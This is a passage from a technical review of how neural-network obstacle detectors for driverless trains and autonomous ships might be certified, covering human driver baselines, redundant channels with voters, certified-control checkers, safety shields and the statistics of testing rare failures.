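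Lahneche and colleagues instead asked how many collisions drivers avoid. Railways record collisions but seldom record the occasions when a driver stopped in time, so the number of obstacles is unknown. To estimate it, they assume that drivers can never stop in time at night or in curves, where they see no more than 100 to 150 metres ahead. Every obstacle in those conditions would then cause a recorded accident, so the accident rate would equal the obstacle rate. They also assume that obstacles are equally common in good visibility, and so attribute any lower accident rate there to drivers stopping in time.

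Of the 921 accidents, 611 had usable locations. Trains did 41.55% of their running in daylight on straight track, but only 33.72% of these accidents happened there. Relative to running, accidents were 28% rarer there than at night or in curves. Lahneche and colleagues conclude that drivers avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% across all conditions.

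The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in where the accidents happened, and the assumptions could shift the result either way. The study counted track as curved if its radius was below 10 kilometres. Track at that threshold bends only 8 metres to the side over 400 metres, so in open country a driver could often see an obstacle and perhaps stop. If drivers avoided some collisions on such gentle curves, obstacles were more common than the study assumes and drivers did better than 28%. On the other hand, wild animals are among the most frequent obstacles. If more of them are on the track after dark, part of the difference between day and night is not due to the driver.

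### Seeing an obstacle and stopping for it

An error rate below 1% can be consistent with a collision rate above 70% because the human error estimates concern whether a driver responds correctly to an obvious obstacle, while Lahneche and colleagues measure whether the train stops before reaching it. If a train is travelling at 160 km/h and the driver sees a person 240 metres ahead and brakes at once, the driver has made no mistake, but the train still hits the person.

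The two measures would lead to very different detectors. Suppose 100 obstacles lie on straight track in daylight and drivers avoid 28 collisions. A long-range detector that found 40 of the obstacles a kilometre away and missed the other 60 could avoid 40 collisions, more than the drivers did. But the train would hit the other 60 at full speed, whereas a driver would have braked late for many of them. Lahneche and colleagues point out that late braking still helps, because a slower collision does less damage and is less likely to derail the train.

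The finding that drivers prevent few collisions is a good reason not to expect a machine to prevent them all, but it doesn't justify a detector that misses most obstacles. A fair comparison of driver and machine would include the distance at which each detects the same obstacle, the speed at impact and the number of collisions.

### Measuring drivers

The distances that Tagiew and Balaji collected show how much a baseline for human drivers depends on its source. In Russian field experiments, drivers detected adults at an average of 323 metres and children at 186 metres. Japanese accident statistics give a median of only 30 metres for fallen rocks. Those statistics include the cases in which the driver saw the rock too late, so they make drivers look worse than a field experiment does.

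Tagiew and Balaji also published 711 measurements from two simulators, in which 43 qualified drivers sounded the horn when they saw a coloured cube. The cubes were 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared about 800 metres ahead, and contrasted strongly or weakly with their surroundings. The drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. In the simulator study *Train Driver Visual Performance*, Cogan and Milius (2024) found that drivers reacted faster to larger objects and to higher contrast, and that the train's speed also mattered.

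The published measurements include reaction times but not how many cubes the drivers missed, so they cannot be compared with a 1% PFD. The drivers also knew what to look for and met up to eight cubes in about half an hour. On a real line they might go months without meeting an obstacle, and they would probably be less alert when one appeared.

In 2025, a German working group was still preparing DIN SPEC 91516, a specification on human driving performance as a basis for setting requirements for AI in automatic trains. Tagiew and Balaji cite it for the view that safety records are the most realistic source of human performance values and theoretical reliability analysis the least. This casts doubt on the error rate of one in a thousand, which comes from theoretical analysis. But railways seldom publish their safety records, and the records leave out most of the obstacles that drivers noticed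 in time.

Tagiew and Balaji hope that the specification will grow into a full standard, with targets based on measurements of how drivers perform. It could then provide the missing number for the comparison with a human driver, at least for camera-based detectors.

### Lookouts at sea

A similar calculation for ships would need more terms. A ship in coastal waters might meet another vessel every hour, so a lookout that missed 1% of them would miss one every hundred hours, far too often for any safety integrity level. Most misses would be harmless, because the courses may not cross, the radar may show the other vessel, or its crew may turn away. The hazard rate depends on how often the ship is on a collision course, how often the lookout misses the other vessel, and how often nothing else prevents the collision. All three vary with the waters, and the last depends heavily on what kind of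 vessel the other one is.

This is one reason why there is no agreed number for the level of safety that IMO describes as "expected of a conventional ship". Collision statistics reflect the combined effect of the lookout, the radar, the officer's decisions and the other crew, so nobody can work out the lookout's miss rate from them. The method of Lahneche and colleagues wouldn't help either, because it needs conditions in which the human can do nothing. There are hardly any at sea, since boats carry lights at night and radar works in fog. Tracks from the automatic identification system could show how often large ships meet, but they leave out small boats without transponders, which are the ones a camera lookout is most needed to detect.

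Search and rescue planners have tables of how far from a ship's track its crew is likely to spot a liferaft or a small boat. These tables would be a demanding baseline for obstacle detection, because search crews know that somebody is out there, unlike an officer four hours into a quiet watch. They may better reflect how well a crew that follows every rule keeps watch than how well an average crew does.

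An Administration could avoid setting an absolute number by testing people and machines side by side. On the container ship's provisional voyages, the crew on the bridge could log every boat they notice while the camera system runs without showing them its results. The Administration would then know which boats the crew and the system each missed, and how far away the others were when each first detected them. It would not know about boats that both missed unless the radar or a chase boat recorded them.

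### Whether matching a human is enough

The case for using humans as the standard is that if a detector prevents as many deaths as the driver it replaces, people are no worse off on average. Demanding much more could keep a useful system out of service. ATO-RISK set its requirements so that safety would never fall below the present level, and predicts that its cautious assumptions will raise it. Lahneche and colleagues similarly ask that a machine be at least as good as a driver, and warn against expecting it to avoid every collision.

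However, an average can hide a change in who is at risk. Suppose drivers miss 1% of people on the track, both those on foot and those in wheelchairs. If one person in twenty uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses 0.5% of people on foot and 10% of wheelchair users misses just under 1% of people overall, but it is ten times as likely as a driver to miss a wheelchair user. This objection is strong, especially since ATO-RISK singles out disabled people and children as needing more protection. A regulator can answer it by requiring the detector to match the driver for each group and in each kind of condition, but this takes many more measurements of drivers than anyone has published.

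Machine errors are also correlated. A tired driver may overlook a low trailer on a level crossing, but the next driver will probably see it. If a network cannot recognise that kind of trailer, every train with the same software will miss it. Accidents may therefore come in clusters, and after the first one the operator may have to stop the whole fleet. The correlation does not by itself raise the expected number of collisions, so it doesn't defeat the argument for matching humans on average. An advantage of shared software is that a successful correction reaches every train, whereas drivers gain little from one another's experience.

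Correlated errors are a bigger problem when engineers rely on one detector to catch what another misses. If two detectors each miss 1% of obstacles and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.01%. That figure may rise to nearly 1% if low sun blinds them at the same time. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore want a statistical test of independence before a developer claims the lower miss rate for the pair.

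## System designs that reduce what the neural network must prove

In the published results that Gleirscher and colleagues consulted, camera-based detectors missed at least 2% of obstacles, whether they used a neural network or conventional image processing. A single such detector cannot meet an hourly target as strict as the one for freight trains. Engineers have therefore looked for designs that do not rely on the network alone to meet the target. They confine learning to as few functions as possible, certify the rest by established methods, and add equipment that catches or overrules the network's mistakes.

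The French rail safety authority, EPSF, leaves room for this approach. Its discussion note *Artificial intelligence* (2023) asks applicants to demonstrate the safety of the whole system, not just the learned model. Applicants must establish the model's accuracy, but they can also take other data into account, such as the output of a second sensor. EPSF calls the note an initial collection of thoughts and says it has no expertise in machine learning, so the note indicates EPSF's views but does not set rules.

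### Confining the learned part

*Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, a 2022 technical report by Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, proposes a controller for driverless trains on open lines. The controller's central program, the kernel, monitors the train's speed, keeps the train within the stretch of line that the signalling system has cleared, and applies the brakes. Four other modules detect obstacles, read signals, locate the train from landmarks and watch passengers at the doors. Within each module, only the part that interprets sensor data may use a neural network. The kernel receives a simple message, such as "obstacle at 300 metres", and responds by fixed rules.

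Engineers can write these rules out in full as a state machine, which lists the controller's possible states and the conditions for moving between them. Existing rail standards can therefore cover the kernel. The rules also cover equipment failures. If the train's position becomes uncertain, for example, it slows down. In more serious cases, a remote operator or a driver who boards the train takes over, and the train cannot return to autonomous operation until someone resets the controller.

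Haxthausen and colleagues left out one of a driver's jobs, noticing faults in the train from odd noises or vibrations, because it is unclear what performance to require. They also advise against letting networks keep learning in service, and recommend that operators retrain them during maintenance and then evaluate them again.

A freight train does not need the passenger module, and it does not have to read signals by camera if it receives them electronically. Its most important learned function is obstacle detection. In Peleska and colleagues' design, an assessor would judge only this function by UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

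### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 requires developers to present a safety case instead of passing a fixed list of tests. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the edition that the rail researchers used, includes long lists of points for developers to consider. UL wrote these lists for cars and did not specifically try to cover other applications, though it expected many of the points to apply to them. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the third edition added self-driving trucks.

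For each autonomous function, the developer identifies the hazards and the measures against them, defines the operational design domain, and works out how sensing, perception, planning and braking contribute to each hazard. If perception uses machine learning, the developer must also justify the choice of training data, keep the test data separate, and show that the network gives correct answers for the right reasons. In an example from Haxthausen and colleagues, a network that monitors the train doors should recognise a child by size and face, not by the doll the child is carrying. A network that consistently failed to recognise people in wheelchairs would be unacceptable even if its average performance were good.

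The standard gives no acceptable failure rate, so a railway has to take its target from elsewhere.

Haxthausen and colleagues conclude that freight trains, metros and trams with this design could be certified, but that high-speed passenger trains could not. In a later report, Peleska and colleagues name only freight trains and metros. High-speed trains are ruled out because experiments have shown reliable obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h. That limit would also rule out regional trains that run at 140 or 160 km/h.

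The assessment was a thought experiment by researchers, and no authority has confirmed it. It also assumes that a conventional program backs up every neural network. Haxthausen and colleagues think a train that relies on neural networks alone cannot be certified at present, because railways have far fewer images than the car industry and cannot estimate error rates as reliably.

### Two channels and a voter

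Gleirscher and colleagues calculate how often such a design would miss an obstacle. They start with a module that has two channels, which do not communicate and have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring. One channel interprets the images with a neural network and the other with conventional image processing. They write that two differently trained networks would also be acceptable, although two of the three researchers had rejected all-neural designs a year earlier.

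A conventional program called the voter compares the results. It reports an obstacle if either channel does. If the channels estimate different distances, it passes on the shorter one, and if the channels disagree for a long time, it reports a fault. The module therefore misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it or the voter fails.

Gleirscher and colleagues check for other causes by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The hazard here is that the module reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. In one branch, the channels disagree but a brief hardware fault prevents the voter from responding. In the other, both channels fail at once, because either both cameras deliver bad images or both programs miss the obstacle.

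The tree leaves out programming errors, on the assumption that developers have used SIL 4 methods throughout. The remaining causes are brief hardware faults, permanent hardware failures and obstacles that the perception software does not recognise. Unrecognised obstacles account for almost all of the calculated risk.

### A test for missing kinds of obstacle

The next step is to look for kinds of obstacle that the network cannot recognise. A mathematical analysis first divides all the images that the network would label as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's answer ever changing. For the conventional channel, images belong to the same class if they take the same path through the program.

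The test uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to complete a set of picture cards if each packet contains one random card. For a set of 50 equally common cards, the average is 225 packets. If card *i* turns up with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx.

In the obstacle test, the cards are the network's classes, and each packet is an image drawn at random from a large database of obstacles on tracks. The test proceeds as follows:

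1. The testers draw images until every class has come up at least once, and repeat this many times.
2. If a substantial number of images fit no class, the network has missed those obstacles. The developers retrain it with more images, work out the new classes and start again.
3. If the runs succeed, the testers suppose that there is another class, made up of obstacles that the network misses. They choose a probability for this class and calculate how many draws would very likely include an example.
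4. They draw that many images. If the network misses none of them, they conclude with a stated confidence that no such class exists.

If the hidden class makes up one in 1,000 obstacles, the testers need 2,995 images for a 95% chance of drawing at least one example. For a class that makes up one in a million, they need about three million.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose the coupon method because counting misses takes too many images when misses are rare. But the method does not save images in this step, since counting alone would support the same conclusion after 2,995 images without a miss. Its advantage is that it shows whether the tests have covered every class the network uses. It cannot find a kind of obstacle that is missing from the database.

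### A test for independence

If the channels miss obstacles independently, engineers can multiply their miss rates. To test this, Gleirscher and colleagues would give both channels the same images and use an explanation method to find the pixels that determined each answer. A chi-squared test, a standard check for a relationship between two sets of observations, would then show whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, developers would retrain the network on different data or change its structure.

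Two channels that use different pixels can still make correlated errors. If one recognises people by their legs and the other by their heads, both might miss a person at dusk because the whole figure is dark. Counting the images in which both channels miss the obstacle tests independence more directly. If each channel misses 4% of the time and their errors are independent, both should miss in about 16 of 10,000 images. A count of 60 would be strong evidence against independence.

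### From one module to three

Gleirscher and colleagues assume, rather than measure, a miss rate of 4% per channel. If the channels' errors are independent, a module misses 4% of 4%, or 0.16%. They also assume the train encounters an obstacle or poor camera conditions twice a day, so the module's hazard rate is 2/24 × 0.0016, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Their paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from these inputs, but either figure is hundreds of times higher than the target.

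The design therefore combines three modules with differently trained networks and different image-processing programs. A voter brakes the train as soon as the modules disagree, so the train continues towards an obstacle only if all three miss it. The hazard rate falls to 2/24 × 0.0016³, or 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This is about one failure in three billion hours, nearly 300 times below the target rate of one in ten million.

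The result depends on these assumptions:

- The train carries freight at no more than 120 km/h, and the target is appropriate for it.
- The signalling system keeps other trains off its track.
- Each channel misses no more than 4% of obstacles.
- The database used to test this contains a random, independent selection of the obstacles that the train will meet.
- Obstacles and poor camera conditions together occur no more than twice a day.
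- All six channels miss obstacles independently.
- At least one channel in a module detects fog, snow or a sandstorm, because successive images contain no shapes or look like random noise. The train then makes an emergency stop.
- Hardware faults in different channels are independent, and the train goes into a safe state as soon as one module disagrees with the others.
- The hardware design and the software, apart from what the networks have learned, contain no dangerous errors.

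Some of these assumptions are cautious. Accident records suggest that a train meets an obstacle once in several thousand hours, rather than the assumed twice a day. The most important assumption is that the misses are independent, because otherwise multiplying the six miss rates is not justified.

EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so engineers may multiply the failure rates of two circuit boards but not the rates at which two networks overlook people. Gleirscher and colleagues turn to UL 4600 for this reason, but engineers would still have to convince an assessor that multiplying the networks' rates is valid.

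The train also brakes if any one of the design's six channels reports an obstacle. If each channel produces one false alarm in 1,000 hours and the alarms rarely coincide, the train brakes unnecessarily about six times every 1,000 hours. The study calculates only the risk of a missed obstacle, so a railway would have to find out separately whether it could keep to a timetable with this design.

### When the same fog defeats both channels

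A second channel helps less if something such as fog can make both miss at once. The table's first column gives the share of each channel's misses caused by something that affects every channel. The last column applies the same share to the six-channel train.

| Misses with a shared cause | Both of two channels miss (1% each) | Hazard rate with six channels (4% each) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |
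| 0.01% | 0.01% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| 1% | 0.02% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| 10% | 0.11% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| 50% | 0.50% | 1.7 × 10⁻³ per hour |
| All | 1% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ per hour |

With six channels, the train exceeds the target of 10⁻⁷ if more than about one miss in 33,000 has a cause that affects all the channels. Ruling that out by testing would require an enormous number of images, so the calculated rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ is not a credible prediction.

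Errors can also be correlated when no single cause makes both channels fail. Suppose each channel misses 9.1% of obstacles at dusk and 0.1% at other times, and a tenth of all encounters happen at dusk. Each channel then misses 1% overall. Even if the misses are independent at any given time of day, both channels miss the same obstacle in 0.083% of encounters, about eight times the 0.01% expected if their misses were fully independent. Some obstacles are harder to detect than others, and the same ones tend to be hard for different programs.

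Gleirscher and colleagues handle thick fog by assuming that the cameras detect it. Dusk, low sun and thin mist are more difficult because the images still contain many shapes. Adding radar or lidar would help more than adding a seventh camera, because these sensors emit their own radio waves or light instead of relying on daylight. Heavy snow can still affect several kinds of sensor at once.

### Checking the network's answer

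Engineers can have a simpler program check the detector's output instead of adding a second detector. In certified control, the network supplies a certificate, which is evidence for its answer, and a conventional program accepts or rejects that certificate. Only the checker then needs to meet the strict software standards. This works if an answer is much easier to check than to find.

Roßbach and Leuschel (2025), in *Certified control for train sign classification*, tested the idea on three German shunting signs. One means stop and the other two allow the train to proceed. All three contain a pair of half-discs and differ mainly in the angle of the half-discs. The network supplies the image, a rectangle around the sign and the sign's name. The checker cuts out the rectangle, traces the outlines in it and looks for two separate shapes of similar size, both at the expected angle. The check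 takes about 0.7 milliseconds.

Roßbach and Leuschel pasted 74,935 signs into 45,472 pictures taken from trains, after blurring, darkening or otherwise degrading many of the signs. They then ran three sizes of the same network with and without the checker.

| Network | Wrong detections without checker | Wrong detections with checker | Correct detections without checker | Correct detections with checker |
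|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3.2 million adjustable numbers) | 17,440 | 1 | 40,563 | 32,902 |
| Medium (11.2 million) | 3,044 | 1 | 49,052 | 39,843 |
| Large (25.9 million) | 10,135 | 0 | 41,598 | 37,793 |

The checker removed almost every wrong detection, but it also rejected between 9% and 19% of the correct ones. With the checker, the three networks identified only 44%, 53% and 50% of all signs. The pictures were deliberately difficult and artificial, so these percentages do not predict performance on a real railway. The prototype checker has not yet been formally verified.

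The checker causes a delay if it rejects a "proceed" sign, but it can cause a collision if it rejects a stop sign. It also cannot find signs that the network missed, so the train needs another source of information for those, such as a map of where the signs are.

### A shield that knows where the signals are

Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, added such a map. They described a small shunting yard and the train's control rules in the B method, a mathematical notation for proving properties of software. The model serves as a safety shield, blocking actions it identifies as unsafe. If the train reaches a place where the map shows a signal but the network detects none, the shield stops the train.

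The researchers ran 500 simulations of each design, with a real network processing images from videos of the route. A run ended when the train got into a dangerous situation or could not continue.

| Design | Average distance (model units) | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shield nor checker | 6.4 | 100% |
| Checker only | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Shield only | 247.8 | 82.8% |
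| Shield and checker | 216.8 | 63.0% |
| Shield, with a checker that ignores stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |

The perfect score in the first row is meaningless, because the network detected a nonexistent stop signal almost immediately and the train hardly moved. More surprisingly, adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe. Sometimes the network correctly identified a "proceed" signal, which then changed to stop. If the checker rejected the new detection, the train continued under the earlier "proceed" signal. The shield did not intervene because the network had already detected a signal at the expected place.

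A safeguard that is sound on its own can therefore still weaken another, so engineers have to test them together. Even with the shield alone, the train got into danger in about one run in six, which is far too often for a railway.

### Proving that the track is free

A checker that can only reject detections helps little when the network misses an obstacle, so the French company CLEARSY reversed the task. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025), presented for the International Union of Railways, describes the company's design, in which the network must provide evidence that the track is free.

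The network uses an image from one camera to propose a path along the rails. A conventional safety controller then looks for the two rails along that path in a second camera's image. It checks that they are parallel and 1,435 millimetres apart, and that the curves and slopes are plausible, then calculates how far the verified path extends. If the network proposes a wrong path, the controller should reject it and report a free distance of zero, so the train stops.

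The reported distance must always be shorter than the actual free distance. Engineers break this safety property down into narrower ones, such as correct formulas, a program that implements them correctly and reliable hardware. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes how to develop the controller with the B method, but does not cover the full certification process.

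CLEARSY trained the network on just 650 images from a train simulation game and reached an accuracy of about 90%, which would be far too low for an ordinary obstacle detector. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) explains that in this design the network's errors should only cause unnecessary stops, because safety depends solely on the controller.

The weak point is the claim that only a free track can look like two parallel lines at the right distance. A person lying lengthwise between the rails or a branch hanging over the track may leave both rails visible. The controller could then work as specified and still report a free track. Henon's presentation reports no tests with obstacles and describes the system as a proof of concept, with poor accuracy at long range because the cameras have no zoom.

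For a light shuttle train called ECOTRAIN, CLEARSY (2026) instead chose a radar that scans a section of track and compares the result with a reference image of the same section. This could reveal an object between the rails if the object reflects enough of the signal.

### Combining sensors at sea

On a ship, radar, AIS and cameras can make up for one another's gaps. Fusion software converts their measurements to a common time and coordinate system, then identifies which ones belong to the same vessel. The time conversion matters because a ship at 15 knots has moved 77 metres by the time its AIS position is ten seconds old.

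Liu and colleagues found that matching often fails in narrow channels. A wrong match can hide an object. If the software links the image of a kayak to the radar echo of a ship behind it, it may treat the two as one vessel at the ship's distance.

The sensors also do not all detect the same things:

| Object | AIS | Radar | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship | Yes, if the transponder works | Strong echo at long range | Visible by day, and by its lights at night |
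| Kayak or rowing boat | Rarely | Weak echo, easily lost among waves | Visible by day at short range |
| Floating log or half-sunken container | No | Often too little above the water | Visible by day at short range, but easy to mistake for a wave |
| Small wooden boat without lights at night | Rarely | Weak echo | Little or nothing, unless a thermal camera detects body heat or a warm engine |

In daylight, the camera may be the only sensor that detects a kayak or debris. At night, an ordinary camera may also miss an unlit boat, so the ship would need a thermal camera.

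Suppose a camera misses 5% of both ships and kayaks, while radar misses 2% of ships and 90% of kayaks. If their errors are independent, the two together miss only 0.1% of ships but 4.5% of kayaks, barely fewer than the camera alone. Developers therefore need the strongest evidence for a ship's learned detector on small objects, for which they also tend to have the fewest training images.

Ships cannot copy the railway voter unchanged, because stopping or turning for every wave that might be an obstacle would be dangerous. When only the camera detects something, the ship could instead slow down, point a second camera at the object and alert the operator.

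CLEARSY's method has no obvious equivalent at sea, because open water has nothing like rails, whose exact shape a controller can check. A shield that checks the cameras against what should be visible is easier to transfer. If a chart shows a buoy ahead, or AIS reports a ship two miles away in clear weather, the camera system should detect it. If it does not, the ship can treat its cameras as unreliable. Passing this check would not show that the cameras can detect a kayak, which appears on no chart and usually has no transponder.

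## What testing can and cannot demonstrate

The calculation for the six-channel train assumed a miss rate of 4% per channel. To replace an assumption like this with evidence, a developer has to present obstacles to the detector and count how many it misses. A few hundred suitable encounters can support a claim that it misses fewer than 1% of obstacles, but no railway could run a test long enough to confirm an hourly failure rate as low as the freight target.

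### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

If a detector misses 1% of obstacles and the encounters are independent, the chance that it finds *n* obstacles in a row is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 obstacles this is 37%, so 100 successes in a row prove little. The chance falls below 5% at 299 obstacles, so a developer whose detector finds all 299 can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%.

Here, 95% confidence means only that a detector that misses 1% or more would fail this test at least 95% of the time, not that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

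For an hourly failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in *t* hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 5% gives *t* = ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ. The table shows how much testing it takes to support some claims at 95% confidence, and how much more it takes if one failure occurs.

| Claim | Testing without a failure | Testing with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 1% of obstacles | 299 encounters | 473 encounters |
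| Misses fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 encounters | About 4,740 encounters |
| Fails less than once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 474,000 hours (54 years) |
| Fails less than once in ten million hours | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 47 million hours (5,400 years) |

The figures in years are for one train running continuously. A hundred trains, each running seven and a half hours a day, would need about 110 years to accumulate 30 million hours.

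Good detectors often fail a test that requires them to find 299 obstacles in a row. A detector that misses 0.5% of obstacles, half the 1% that the target allows, passes only 22% of the time. One that misses 0.1% still fails about one test in four. The developer can plan a longer test that tolerates a few misses, but has to fix its length and the permitted number of misses beforehand to rule out testing until the results look good.

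### Two warnings from 1993

Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of arithmetic to life-critical software. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than 1.1 million years to see a single failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

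Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which testers remove each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% by the sixth stage of debugging. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

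Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that if an assessor knows only that a system has run for *t₀* hours without failing, its chance of surviving another *t* hours is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). By this formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An assessor who wants much more assurance than this needs strong evidence from outside the test.

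Both arguments depend only on the software's inputs and outputs, so they also apply to neural networks. They count most against using tests to demonstrate strict hourly targets. The 1% target for regional trains requires far less testing, provided that the 299 encounters are representative.

### When 299 tests are not enough

A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 300 in half a minute, but if they all show the same person on the track, the test contains only one encounter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) therefore counts each decision by the software as a trial, rather than each camera sample, and notes that even successive decisions are only roughly independent.

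The results of separate encounters can also be correlated. For example, low sun might make a detector miss three people in one evening after a month without a miss. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) work out what an assessor can claim when failures may cluster in this way. In some of their scenarios, a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with some failures. One explanation is that testers would also see a perfect record if they kept repeating the same easy situation, whereas a few isolated failures suggest that the tests varied.

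The obstacles also have to be a random sample of those the train will meet. Suppose a detector misses 0.2% of people in light clothing and 5% of people in dark clothing. If one in ten people in a staged test wears dark clothing, the average miss rate is 0.68%, which meets the 1% target. If half the people on the real line wear dark clothing, the rate is 2.6%. Adding more staged encounters in the same proportions would make the developer more confident in the 0.68% figure without correcting it.

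Finally, the count applies only to one version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if the tests were run on the same version. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so a developer who adds pictures of dark coats to fix one kind of missed detection may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. Strictly, the developer has to restart the count from zero after each change.

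### How much prior evidence can save

Assessors seldom start from complete ignorance, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how they can use what they already know. Their conservative Bayesian method asks the assessor for a limited statement, such as 90% confidence that a system already meets a stricter engineering goal. It then assumes the worst about everything the assessor has not stated. If θ is that initial confidence, ε the goal and *p* the limit to be demonstrated, the confidence after *n* trials without a failure is at least

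θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. Showing with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a fatality by the classical method. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than that needs only 69 million. An assessor who gives this only a 10% chance needs 476 million. The same formula gives the following figures for trains:

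| Initial confidence that the detector is 100 times better than required | Encounters to show a miss rate below 1% | Hours to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (classical method) | 299 | 30 million |
| 90% | 76 | 7.5 million |
| 10% | 517 | 52 million |

Strong prior evidence therefore cuts the required testing to about a quarter. This makes the 1% target much easier to meet, but 7.5 million hours of testing would still take one train about 860 years, running continuously.

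The saving depends entirely on the 90%, which an assessor has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from simple safety equipment that engineers can verify by established methods. This could work for a conventional controller that checks the network's outputs. The figure is much harder to justify for a network on its own, because most evidence of a network's reliability comes from testing it.

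Prior evidence can also reduce the testing a new version needs, though less than a developer might hope. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version must drive about 19 million more. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version. The old version needed fewer because the assessor began with 90% confidence that it met the strict goal, but knows about the new version only by comparison with the old one.

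### Counting pictures or encounters

Developers usually report recall per picture, but the 1% target applies to encounters. Suppose a train travels at 40 km/h and a person on the track is close enough to detect at 150 metres. At the deceleration used earlier, 1 m/s², the train needs about 62 metres to stop. At ten pictures a second, the camera takes about 80 pictures while the train still has room to stop and another 55 once it is too late. Three imaginary detectors each go through 100 such approaches.

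| Detector | What it misses | Recall per picture | People detected in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every fifth picture in every approach | 80% | 100 of 100 |
| B | Every picture in five approaches, where the person wears a dark coat | 95% | 95 of 100 |
| C | Every picture taken while the train can still stop | 41% | None |

Detector A finds everyone, even if the software waits for three successive detections before it brakes, but it has lower recall per picture than detector B. A developer who compared the detectors on that measure would choose B, which lets the train hit five people.

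Detector C's recall could easily jump without any improvement in the detector. If the train stood 20 metres from the person for a minute, the camera would add 600 pictures in which C detects the person. A useful test report would therefore state how many encounters there were, how far away the detector first found each obstacle, and whether the train could still have stopped in time.

False alarms need similar treatment. A false detection in a single picture is harmless if the software ignores it, but a shadow mistaken for an obstacle in 20 pictures in a row can stop the train. The operator needs to know how many times per hour the train brakes unnecessarily. Salako and Muhammad also advise recording misses and false alarms separately. They show that an assessor who knows only the total number of errors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious.

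### What rail trials have measured

From June to September 2025, a converted Dutch passenger train drove itself between Hengelo and Enschede with a safety driver but no passengers on board. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 autonomous runs totalling 392 km and 9 hours 45 minutes. All the runs were in daylight, and most were in dry weather.

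In separate tests with the train standing still, the stereo camera consistently detected a person up to 50 metres away and another train or a buffer stop up to 70 metres away. A second sensor unit, which combined lidar with a zoom camera, detected a person up to 70 metres away and a train or buffer stop up to 90 metres away. Its camera could detect objects farther away, but beyond 90 metres the lidar returned too few points to locate them. Only the stereo camera was active during the runs.

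The collision avoidance system performed well at 20 km/h, but the line allows 125 km/h. The table compares the two speeds, again assuming a deceleration of 1 m/s². It includes the 418 milliseconds that the onboard computers may take to process an image and request braking, but not the time the brakes take to build up force.

| | 20 km/h | 125 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during processing | 2 m | 15 m |
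| Braking distance | 15 m | 603 m |
| Total stopping distance | 18 m | 617 m |
| Outcome if the camera detects a person at 50 m | Train stops 32 m short | Train hits the person at about 121 km/h |

Even a perfect detector with this range would be useless at line speed. The range is better suited to the trial's main purpose of moving trains between platforms and sidings.

Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacles during the runs. False alarms included people standing near the platform edge but behind the safety line, and trains on the neighbouring track in curves. These alarms often made the train slow down in stations. On 600 validation images, however, the network did miss obstacles, mainly distant ones and some in crowds or groups of parked vehicles. The validation images and the 8,835 training images all came from the project's own tests, so the results are weak evidence of how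 the network would perform on another line.

The trial shows that the components can work together on a real railway, but it provides very little statistical evidence about detecting people on the track. At least ten tests used a mannequin in an adult-size reflective vest, because staff in a shunting yard wear them. Ten independent tests without a miss would support only the claim that the miss rate is below 26%, and only for people in such vests. The team also changed the software during the trial and had a reasonably stable version only by the start of the second and final week of dynamic testing.

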